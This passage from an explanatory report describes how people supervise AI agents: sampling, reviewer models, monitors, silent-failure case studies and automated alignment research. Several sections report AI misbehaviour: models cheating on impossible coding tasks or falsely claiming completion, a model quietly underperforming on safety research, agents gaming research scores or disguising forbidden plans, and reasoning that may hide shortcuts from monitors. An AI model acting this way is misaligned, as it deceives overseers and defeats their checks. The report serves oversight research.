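Most supervisors don't know what share of errors they recognize. They can estimate it by asking someone who knows the subject to plant twenty errors in a copy of the work, then counting how many they find. This estimate can mislead because it averages across different kinds of error. A supervisor who spots 80% of one kind and none of another equally common kind will average 40%, but will never find the second kind, however many times they check.

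Checking a sample also won't catch every error. In a table of 5,000 entries with 100 mistakes, a sample of 50 will contain about one. The sample is useful for deciding whether to accept the table or send it back. The manager should choose the entries with random numbers, after the agent has finished. For payslips from a single program, the manager should still check one employee of each kind.

Checking a finished table also doesn't reveal what is missing from it. *The Fourth Rule of The Foundry* (Bryson, 2026) describes an agent whose job was to read code and report what was in it. The reports were tidy and confident, but on a bad day they left out about a quarter of the code, because the agent never mentioned the files it hadn't opened. Someone who checked only the statements in the report might have found every one of them true. To catch omissions, the manager can also sample from the source,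 for example by pulling 50 invoices at random from the folder and looking for each one in the table. This would probably help the people in Anthropic's interviews, who were less confident about judging whether work was complete than whether it was correct.

### Questioning the agent about its conclusions

Supervisors can ask an agent to explain its conclusions even when they have no reference or known answer and could not judge a sample of its work. Neely (2026), in *Supervising AI*, retells the story of a consultant who spent five hours with Claude Code turning her method for mapping a company's workflows into an agent. Claude designed the data structures and wrote code that she could not have written and cannot fully understand.

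Claude once reported finding an error they hadn't noticed. Her first reaction was "sounds good", but an hour later she began to wonder how many other errors nobody had found. She would also have to explain to a client why one workflow scored higher than another, and "Claude told me" would not be enough.

She had Claude build a visualization of what it had made, kept it open, and questioned anything that didn't sound right, such as how a workflow got its score, why it ranked above another, or where an assumption came from. Each question brought out a decision Claude had made on her behalf. She knew her own method well enough to object to a bad decision once she saw it. Neely compares this to questioning an expert witness on the conclusion instead of the method, and acknowledges that it is slow and gives no certainty.

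Claude made both the picture and the code, and the picture may not match what the code does. Its explanation of a score may be a plausible story it made up when she asked. She also questions only what looks odd to her, so she won't question a wrong ranking that looks sensible. Even if Claude answered all her questions perfectly, she still wouldn't know how many errors are left, which was her first worry.

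Questions are still worth asking, since the answers can include something she can check another way. If Claude says a workflow scored highly because it involves four handovers between departments, she can count the handovers and work out the score by hand. Litt (2026), in *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, suggests having agents build "micro-worlds", small interactive models that a person can play with to understand a system. If the consultant's picture ran on the real code, she could remove two handovers and see whether the score changed. If it didn't, she would know that either the explanation or the code was wrong.

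## AI reviewers and automated monitors

Neely's consultant never learned how many errors were left in her agent, because she could only ask about what looked odd to her. A second model might find some of the errors she missed, since it can read thousands of lines in minutes and can program even if she can't. A supervisor can delegate checking to an *AI reviewer*, a separate model or a fresh copy of the same one that looks for faults in the work. They can also use a *monitor*, an automatic check that runs during or after the work and flags problems. The supervisor still has to decide how far to trust the reports from either one.

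### When an agent checks its own work

The simplest reviewer is the agent that did the work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 89 command-line tasks, three times each. For each run, the researchers found the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the computer's state at that point and ran the task's official test on it. This let them compare the agent's conclusion from its own checks with the test result.

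Agents checked their first complete solution 99.5% of the time. When a check found a fault, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. But the checks found faults in only 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents fixed only about half of those.

| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions detected | Solution right when the check found no fault | Detected errors repaired | Final solution right |
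|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (a small model) | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 52% | 49% | 57% |

On average, a solution that passed the agent's own check was right only 52% of the time, partly because most first solutions were wrong. Out of 100 first solutions, about 32 were right, and the checks passed about 29 of those along with 26 of the 68 wrong ones. If 90 of the 100 had been right, the same checks would have passed 81 right solutions and 4 wrong ones, and a pass would have been correct 95% of the time. An agent's report that all checks passed is therefore most reliable on the kind of task the agent usually gets right.

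GPT-5.5 detected a smaller share of its own errors than the small Qwen model did, perhaps because the mistakes a strong model still makes are hard to see. Self-checking is still worthwhile, since the share of correct solutions rose by 25 points between the first solution and the final one. These figures are approximate because other models labelled what happened in each run, and their labels matched human labels only 77% to 87% of the time on a small sample.

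Some models are much worse than others at judging their own work. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) asked models to modernize old code and then say whether it still behaved the same way. The models approved 83 of the 262 versions (32%) in which they had changed the behaviour. Five models caught essentially all of their own errors, while five others missed 20% to 100% of theirs. The model that made the most errors was among the first five, so a supervisor can't tell from the quality of a model's work how well it will review that work.

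### A fresh copy of the same model

An agent that reviews its work in the same session still has the whole conversation in its context, including any reasoning that led to a mistake. Many people therefore start a new copy that sees only the finished work. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes a system at GA technologies that starts three types of reviewer without the conversation history. One sees only the code, another can consult outside sources, and the third reads the rules the company has collected.

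In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether a model reviews work better in a fresh session than in the original one. The test used 30 pieces of work, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that match one. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% and reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%.

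*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) summarizes an earlier experiment in which a second round of review raised false alarms by 62% without finding more real errors. Typing "check it again" in the same session may therefore do more harm than good. If the office manager wants another opinion on the payroll program, starting a new session takes almost no effort.

### A model from another developer

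In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song tested models from other developers on the same 150 planted errors, in work produced by Claude Opus 4.6. A fresh copy of Claude found 56 of the errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Together, Claude and GPT-5.4 found 85 (57%), whereas two fresh copies of Claude found 64 (43%).

GPT-5.4 may have done well because it was the better reviewer, rather than because it came from a different developer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of the 145 errors, nearly as many as the 82 found by the mixed pair. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, showed no advantage over Claude reviewing its own work. The choice may also depend on the material, since Claude scored highest on code while the outside models all did better on the tutorials.

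Even the best pair missed 65 of the 150 planted errors. The reviewers also raised many points that matched no planted error. Only 29% of GPT-5.4's reports matched one, although some of the rest may have been real faults that nobody had planted. The severity labels give little guidance to a supervisor who can't judge the reports, because the outside reviewers marked 70% of their matching reports as major or critical, but also 55% of the others.

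The size of the advantage is uncertain because a program decided which reports matched, all the work was in Korean, and the records of Claude's reviews lack the raw output. The three rounds of fresh Claude reviews also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across the rounds, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%.

A reviewer that is free to rewrite good work can also make it worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer couldn't run code and had to return a complete program, either the original or its own version.

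| Writer | Right without review | Right after Claude's review | Right after Codex's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, Claude fixed 26 of Codex's programs and broke 5, while Codex fixed 3 of Claude's and broke 13. In one case, Codex replaced a working method with one that failed. The researchers tested only one pair of models on self-contained contest problems, and a reviewer that could run tests would probably do less damage. They suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether to change anything. A supervisor can go further and have the reviewer report faults without editing, as the critics in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did. The agent can then confirm each fault with a test before changing the program.

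### Why a second reviewer may add little

Reviewers tend to miss the same faults, because some faults are hard for everyone and because models learn from similar material. A second reviewer therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults, both would miss 9% (30% × 30%) with independent errors, but more than that when they tend to miss the same ones.

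The correlation between the two reviewers' misses measures this overlap. At 0, one reviewer missing a fault doesn't change the chance that the other misses it, and at 1 both miss the same faults. If each reviewer misses a share *p* of the faults and the correlation is *ρ*, the share both miss is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.3 and *ρ* = 0.5, that share is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195.

| Correlation between the reviewers' misses | Faults that both miss |
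|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% |
| 0.75 | 25% |
| 1 | 30% |

If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, adding the second reviewer cuts the share of faults missed from 30% to 19.5%, half the reduction it would achieve if their misses were independent. The second reviewer misses 65% of the faults the first reviewer missed, compared with 30% of faults overall.

In Song's results, Claude and GPT-5.4 both missed 65 of the 150 errors. If they had missed errors independently, both would have missed about 54, which suggests that the real correlation between their misses is roughly 0.3.

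*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found that the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. When errors correlate at *ρ*, averaging *n* answers is worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Thirty answers were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more models would not raise that above 1.7. Finding faults is a different task from estimating quantities, and larger models may behave differently, but the result is a reason to be wary of counting votes, since thirty models that agree may be little better evidence than two.

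Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. According to Song's summary of that work, when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Supervisors can make two checks less alike by giving each the task in a different form. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate requirements into formal languages that a computer can check. When two translations in the same language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time on one set of problems and 10.1% on another. With two different languages, the figures fell to 21.9% and 5.7%. This gain is modest, so checking the payroll against different evidence, such as the employment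 contracts or the bookkeeper's old payslips, would probably help more.

### Tools that pick out decisions for a person

A monitor can search the agent's record for decisions that the supervisor would have wanted to make, rather than judge the work itself. This is often more useful to a supervisor who can't read code. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that chose to clean up after a session in a way that risked deleting data the user wanted to keep.

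The AgentMonBench benchmark has three sets of 100 cases. In the first, the code contains important rules that the written requirements don't mention. In the second, the code departs from its documentation but still passes its tests. The third consists of real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent did. The monitor sees only the record before the objection and must name the decision that most needs the user's attention.

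On the real sessions, eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 for how well their choice matched the actual objection. Sun and colleagues also built a tool that groups each request with the actions and responses that followed it and links related tasks. With the tool, the scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.52.

These scores don't show how often a monitor interrupts for no reason, so the team also gave three of the models 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that did not. The last two columns of the table apply the results to an imaginary 1,000 sessions, 100 of which need the supervisor's attention.

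| Model, with the grouping tool | Flagged when there was something to raise | Flagged when there was not | Useful alarms in 1,000 sessions | False alarms in 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% | 94 | 756 |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% | 58 | 270 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% | 54 | 144 |

GPT-5.6 Luna has the best detection rate but is almost useless as a filter, because the supervisor would still have to review 850 of the 1,000 sessions. GLM-5.3 cuts that to 198 sessions but misses 46 of the 100 that matter. Anyone choosing a monitor therefore needs to know both its detection rate and its false positive rate.

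A good alarm gives the supervisor a question they can answer. In one of five trials, Codex had to choose the best setting for a program that sorts cases into two groups. One setting was 70% accurate and found every case the program was looking for. The other was 80% accurate but found only a third of those cases. Without the monitor, Codex chose the second setting and explained its choice afterward, but with the monitor, it stopped and asked whether accuracy or the share of cases found mattered more.

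In another trial, one version of a program scored 90 out of 120 and the standard version scored 86. Without the monitor, Codex reported an improvement. With the monitor, Codex found that some of the training examples came from the data used for scoring, told the user and kept the standard version. Sun and colleagues adapted all five trials from known problems and ran each once with the monitor and once without, so the trials are more illustrations than measurements. But the office manager would clearly benefit from an alert such as "the program counts overtime by the month; is that what you want?"

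### The healthcare platform

The woman who runs the healthcare practice's scheduling and payroll platform used many of these methods together. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records. She had added checks as things went wrong rather than planning them in advance.

At the start of each session, the main agent reread a rulebook and the current task list. The operator described the feature she wanted, then approved the agent's plan or asked for changes. After the code passed the project's tests, a fresh copy of Claude reviewed it, and the operator tried the feature on a private copy of the platform. Occasionally she had new agents audit larger parts of the system. For hard decisions, she put the same question to models from several developers without showing any of them the others' answers. When someone confirmed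 a fault, the agent fixed it, looked for similar ones elsewhere and, where appropriate, added a test to catch it if it recurred.

She delegated the programming and much of the technical review but kept the decisions with lasting consequences, including which lessons went into the rulebook and which changes went live. The agents had no access to the platform's live data.

Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with four published lists of security concerns that nobody on the project had consulted while building the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items (82%). That is a good result for someone without training in software engineering, but it doesn't show that the platform is secure. The lists are public, so the models may have learned them in training.

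The checks themselves turned out to be unreliable in four ways:

- **Backups.** Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- **A stopped audit.** One audit stopped running and raised no alarm. Nothing distinguished this from an audit that had found no problems.
- **A misleading pass rate.** One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 4 of 40 checks never ran and the other 36 passed, such a report would show 100%.
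- **A harmful repair.** One monitor mistook a long but legitimate job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it automatically. This disrupted the platform's operations and was the most serious of the incidents.

The operator could test a page by using it, but she relied on other software to report whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished. The clearest failures occurred where she relied on these reports. She had built both the platform and its checks, so the account may be too favourable. There was also no comparison case, so nobody can say whether her methods reduced the number of faults.

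### A record of 22 silent failures

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, collects notes and sends its owner summaries. It had 4,286 tests and 827 further checks. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator showed no problem. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days.

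In one incident, a badly encoded character caused a request to fail, and the error messages ended up in a file that was supposed to contain news for the next model to analyze. That model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the assistant delivered it as a routine summary. An ordinary program would probably have crashed or printed the error, but a language model can turn the same error into a plausible paragraph.

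People caught about 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing something wrong, such as a shallow or missing summary. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks that existed beforehand could have caught each one. None could have done so fully, and two could have given a partial warning. Twelve of the 15 failures involved something nobody had thought to check. Wu judged that the checks added afterwards would block at least a large part of a repeat in 13 cases (87%).

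The zero is less damning than it seems because Wu recorded only failures that had already slipped past the automatic checks, which leaves out anything those checks caught. The 87% is also Wu's own judgement. Wu owns and runs the system, and Claude helped build it and write the study. Like the healthcare case, this is a single system described by someone close to it, and another owner might read the output less attentively.

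Even so, both records suggest that automatic checks are best at stopping failures that have happened before. Someone has to look at the product itself to catch new kinds of failure. Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the assistant's output as a user would, and doesn't allow any programming during that time. The office manager could do the same with the payslips of a few people whose hours they remember.

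Wu also had a model criticize the assistant's output each day. The model found real problems, including a fabrication, but it also made mistakes, once reporting that a complete text had been cut short.

### Testing the checks

The healthcare operator said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." She would recreate a failure on purpose and confirm that the right test failed. Wu adopted the same practice and discovered that 67 checks had passed for months because they were running empty code. Wu found them only when a deliberate fault failed to set off a new check.

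The office manager can do this without reading code. In a copy of the payroll program, the agent restores the rule that counts overtime by the month, and the manager reruns the test with the invented employee. If the test still passes, it is worthless. The manager should also check the payslip, in case the agent said it had changed the rule but hadn't.

The other failures in the two cases suggest further precautions.

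| Precaution | Failure it guards against | Payroll example |
|---|---|---|
| Check the outcome itself | Monitors that confirm backup steps but not a usable backup | Restore last month's timesheets from the backup and open one |
| Require proof that the check ran | An audit that stops without an alarm | Each check records the date and the number of payslips it read |
| Count missing results | A pass rate that leaves out checks that never ran | "36 passed, 0 failed, 4 gave no result" |
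| Limit what a monitor may do | An automatic repair that disrupts real work | The monitor can hold a payment but can't change it |

Proof that a check ran should include what data it could read. When backups in Wu's system failed for 60 days, the diagnostic tools lacked permission to read the relevant files and returned nothing, which the system recorded as normal. A check that reads no payslips should report that it read none, rather than that it found no errors.

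An alarm also shouldn't depend on the system it watches. The program that handled messages for Wu's assistant was once down for nine hours, and none of three alarms worked. One filtered out even emergency messages during quiet hours. Wu now sends the alarm for that failure by a separate route. A manager can get similar protection by expecting a short message after every payroll run and treating a missing message as an alarm.

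Wu's experience also supports limiting a monitor's powers. An audit meant only to compare the planned schedule with the actual one could also make corrections, and it created duplicate entries three times. Wu now requires audits to only observe. Holding a payment can cause harm if it delays someone's wages, so a person should hear about any hold immediately.

Even a monitor that works will miss some cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a monitor to look for cheating when it tests AI models. To estimate how many cases the monitor misses, AISI ran it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. AISI therefore presents its counts as lower bounds. A supervisor should likewise treat the number of problems a monitor reports as a minimum.

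### Estimating how many faults remain

Planted faults can also help answer the consultant's question of how many errors nobody has found. Suppose an accountant who knows payroll software plants 20 faults in a copy of the program, and an AI reviewer that hasn't been told about them examines the copy. The reviewer finds 8 of the planted faults and 6 real ones.

The reviewer found 8 of the 20 planted faults (40%) and 6 real ones. If it also found 40% of the real faults, there are about 15 in total (6 ÷ 0.4), and about 9 remain hidden. Without this estimate, the six faults found could suggest that the review was thorough.

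The estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 planted faults. The reviewer's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%, which would put the total between about 10 and 27. Chance in which real faults the reviewer found widens that range further. The estimate also assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, so it will be too low if the planted faults are too obvious. If the reviewer finds 40% of the planted faults but only 20% of the real ones, 24 real faults remain hidden instead of the estimated 9. The accountant should therefore model the planted faults on mistakes that agents have actually made. The supervisor should also confirm that the 6 faults counted as real are genuine, because any false alarm among them would inflate the estimate.

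A supervisor with two reviewers can estimate the total number of faults without planting any. The estimate is the number one reviewer found times the number the other found, divided by the number they both found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The method works only if the reviewers find faults independently. When two AI reviewers tend to miss the same faults, the estimate is too low. In Song's data, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, which gives an estimate of about 102, but Song had planted 150.

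### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A monitor can read this text for signs of trouble that don't appear in the final report, such as a plan to skip a difficult step. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might weaken as models improve.

However, written reasoning is an incomplete record. A model can work out part of an answer without writing it down, and it may not mention something that influenced the answer.

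Training can make the record even less informative. If a developer penalizes a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning them without taking any fewer.

Most supervisors have no say in how a developer trains its models, but they can still use a model's reasoning if the harness displays it. If the reasoning shows that the agent plans to estimate the tax rates because it can't find the official tables, that is worth acting on at once. Reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence, and the supervisor should still check the rates against the tables.

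## Research and other work with no clear test

The office manager can check a tax rate against the official tables, but many questions have answers that can't be looked up. Suppose the manager asks an agent why so many people have left the firm this year. The agent reads the personnel files and exit interviews and reports that people are leaving because of low pay. The manager finds this convincing because most of those who left said the same. But people who resign may blame their pay to avoid criticizing their boss, in which case reading more interviews would make the manager more confident in the wrong answer.

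Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, call work like this a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*. A task is *fuzzy* if it has no clear criterion for a good result, so reasonable experts may disagree about whether a result is good. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. It is hard to define what makes a picture show a bus, but people can easily recognize one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when people's judgement of the result is systematically flawed. People then tend to make the same mistake, so asking more of them helps little.

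Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Physics recovered from this mistake because later experiments corrected it. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, worry that a mistake in AI safety research could do enormous harm before anyone corrects it.

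### How honest research could give false assurance

A leading proposal for making very powerful AI safe is to have agents do more and more of the research. Today's agents and human researchers would study whether the next model is safe. If it seemed safe, the developer would put it to work helping to study the model after that. Each round would have to produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.

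Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming. They set aside deliberate sabotage as a separate problem.

The argument begins with the difficulty of measuring safety, which few safety researchers would dispute. A developer cannot put an advanced model where it could cause serious harm and wait to see what it does. Researchers have to study proxies, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then someone has to judge how much the results reveal about the advanced model.

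Bowkis and colleagues next argue, as Greenblatt does, that training rewards work that merely looks good if graders cannot tell it from good work. They add that training therefore removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. They cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But the developers caught these cases, so they don't show that the surviving errors will be unusually hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues infer that from how training works.

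Agents may also make mistakes that no human would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model taking the test know what it is for. A reviewer looking for the mistakes people usually make might not check the file name. The idea that agents will make such inhuman mistakes is plausible but mostly conjecture.

Combining many findings creates a further problem. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose they all rely on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, all ten papers are wrong, so the chance of that is at least 10%. Even if each paper states its own uncertainty accurately,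 an overall assessment that treats their errors as independent will be far too confident.

Experiments with AI reviewers provide good evidence that models share errors, but they only tested models on finding faults and answering questions. Nobody knows how strongly the errors in agents' research findings would be correlated. Human researchers also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make the problem worse, because many copies of one model would do the work and would produce far more of it. Asking an agent to pick out the few papers that matter doesn't solve the problem, because the assessment then depends on the agent's choice.

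The most speculative premise is that some safety arguments will rely on concepts people cannot follow. Mathematicians could accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without following it if the proof checker Lean had checked every step, but no such program can check the claim that a model is safe.

The combined effect of these problems is unknown. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write down what they intend or do something obviously deceptive. They expect these signs to become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI discovered that one of its models quietly did less on safety research. This is an early sign that monitors can miss poor work in this field, although the problem was reduced effort rather than false conclusions.

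### Judging the researcher as well as the research

A year earlier, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was more hopeful in his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. For example, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can study the book or find out who wrote it and how.

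People use both kinds of evidence about their colleagues, often without noticing. A researcher who reads a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer. That evidence is harder to get for an agent, so the paper itself needs a stricter check. Carlsmith suggests that researchers can learn more about the agent by examining the model's inner workings and by studying how it behaves on tasks they can check, to predict how it will behave on tasks they can't. His idea of process is broader than Ought's because it includes the model and its training as well as the steps of the work.

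The first approach depends on a prediction that may be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure whether good performance carries over to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on it.

Carlsmith also sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some work, people try to improve a number, such as how often a model gives honest answers on a test. Other work resembles ordinary science, where people interpret experiments and test their interpretations with further experiments. In *conceptual* research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people have little to go on except thought and argument, and they have a poor record of settling disagreements.

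He therefore recommends automating the experimental work first. People have a fairly good record of evaluating experiments, and agents could run huge numbers of them. Many of these could test ways of overseeing AI, which would help people evaluate the conceptual work. The first target is also modest, because the agents only need to match the best human researchers. He adds that companies have a commercial reason to solve similar evaluation problems, because they need to do so to automate other research. However, the solutions may come too late for safety.

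Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that somebody must eventually combine the experimental results into an estimate of risk, and that this is partly conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do most of it themselves for the first agents that match top researchers. Bowkis and colleagues think it could go wrong even if every experiment is sound. Starting with experiments would help a lot with the harder conceptual work if Carlsmith is right, but if he is wrong, it would produce a lot of evidence that nobody could combine into a sound estimate.

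### Questions whose answers people already know

Another reply is to test agents on research that people have already done. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, suggests keeping everything written after 2020 out of an agent's training data and seeing how many of the next five years' discoveries it can make. The researchers already know those discoveries, so they can mark the results.

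Clymer acknowledges that the method would not work on an agent that only pretended to look for the truth. A commenter argued that the agent must also be unable to tell original research from work that people know how to check, since it might be more careful when it expects a check. Hiding the difference could mean withholding so much information that the agent can't do the research well.

*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a similar small test from August 2026, gave seven models the main finding of each of four recent safety papers, with the supporting results hidden, and let them propose up to 64 experiments. Together, the models proposed experiments that matched all eight hidden results for one paper, but only two of seven for another. Claude Fable 5 did no better than the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 on any of the four papers.

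A commenter showed that the test's check for memorized papers was faulty, but both sides concluded that memorization probably hadn't affected the results. The commenter was more worried about the small sample. In the hardest paper, five of the seven hidden results concerned one technique, so the low score partly reflects a single idea the models missed.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. Six models read the literature in four research areas up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what people in those areas published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches.

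Both tests use what people did as the right answer, so an agent that proposed a better experiment than the one in the paper would get no credit. The tests can therefore show whether an agent thinks like a good researcher, but they are less useful for judging an agent that might be better than one.

### Ten failures that agents could measure

Agents do much better when they can measure their progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents at Anthropic work on ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

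Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, in a repeating cycle:

1. The agent searched the literature, chose a training method and described it in a short paper.
2. A monitor compared the paper with the agent's code and rejected any method that broke the rules, for example by training on the test questions.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes.
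4. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agent used the score to choose its next method.

Several details made the scores hard to game. The agent had to write its paper before it saw any results, so it couldn't change its explanation afterwards. The program disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. It also combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so an agent had to improve on every benchmark. If a method closes 60% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero. The researchers also kept one benchmark secret from the agents.

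For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on the secret benchmark. The chosen methods also worked on larger models and, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, on almost all the failures. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. A supervisor who gives an agent a target should therefore use several measures and keep at least one hidden.

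Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But unlike the agents, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it is partly luck. Chen and colleagues conclude only that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

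The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) and may have missed more. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Some agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data, and others disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on this data scored 65% on a test of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. This is encouraging for the plan of having each model help make the next one safe, but the test covers only failures that people already knew about.

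Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They chose these failures because benchmarks existed for them, so people had already decided which behaviours mattered and how to measure them. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) recommends delegating this kind of task, even to an agent that nobody fully trusts, because anyone can verify the number at the end. People would then have more time to decide which numbers are worth improving.

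### Choosing between research proposals

There is no such number for choosing what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can recognize a good AI safety proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 experiment proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores.

The researchers often disagreed. Before the discussions, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about after a discussion. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. Others came from deeper differences, such as different expectations about how well a technique would work elsewhere, or different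 views on whether novelty matters more than practicality.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with 77% of these choices. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%. No other model, including the newer Claude Opus 5, did clearly better than chance.

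A low score doesn't prove that a model has poor judgement, because the answers counted as correct are the opinions of a few researchers. A model with better judgement than theirs would also disagree with them. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The reader also objected that the models had used little text to reason and could not search the web.

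Other evidence against the models doesn't depend on the researchers' opinions. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also favoured proposals that closely answered the question behind them, despite instructions not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs affected.

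### Why a score makes such a difference

Models have some judgement about research. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models planned experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate agent wrote all the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Choosing the next experiment takes judgement, but each experiment produced a result, and the problem was fixed in advance.

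In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar divide in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

One explanation is that a score lets an agent succeed without knowing in advance which idea is good. The agents at Anthropic could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the models in TASTE had to choose between two proposals before anyone ran either experiment. A score also helps the supervisor, who can pick the best of 150 methods without understanding any of them. Without a score, the supervisor has to rely on someone's judgement, and in TASTE even the experts disagreed.

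So even if the agent has built the office manager an accurate staffing forecast, that is weak evidence that the agent is right about why people are leaving.

### What a supervisor can still do

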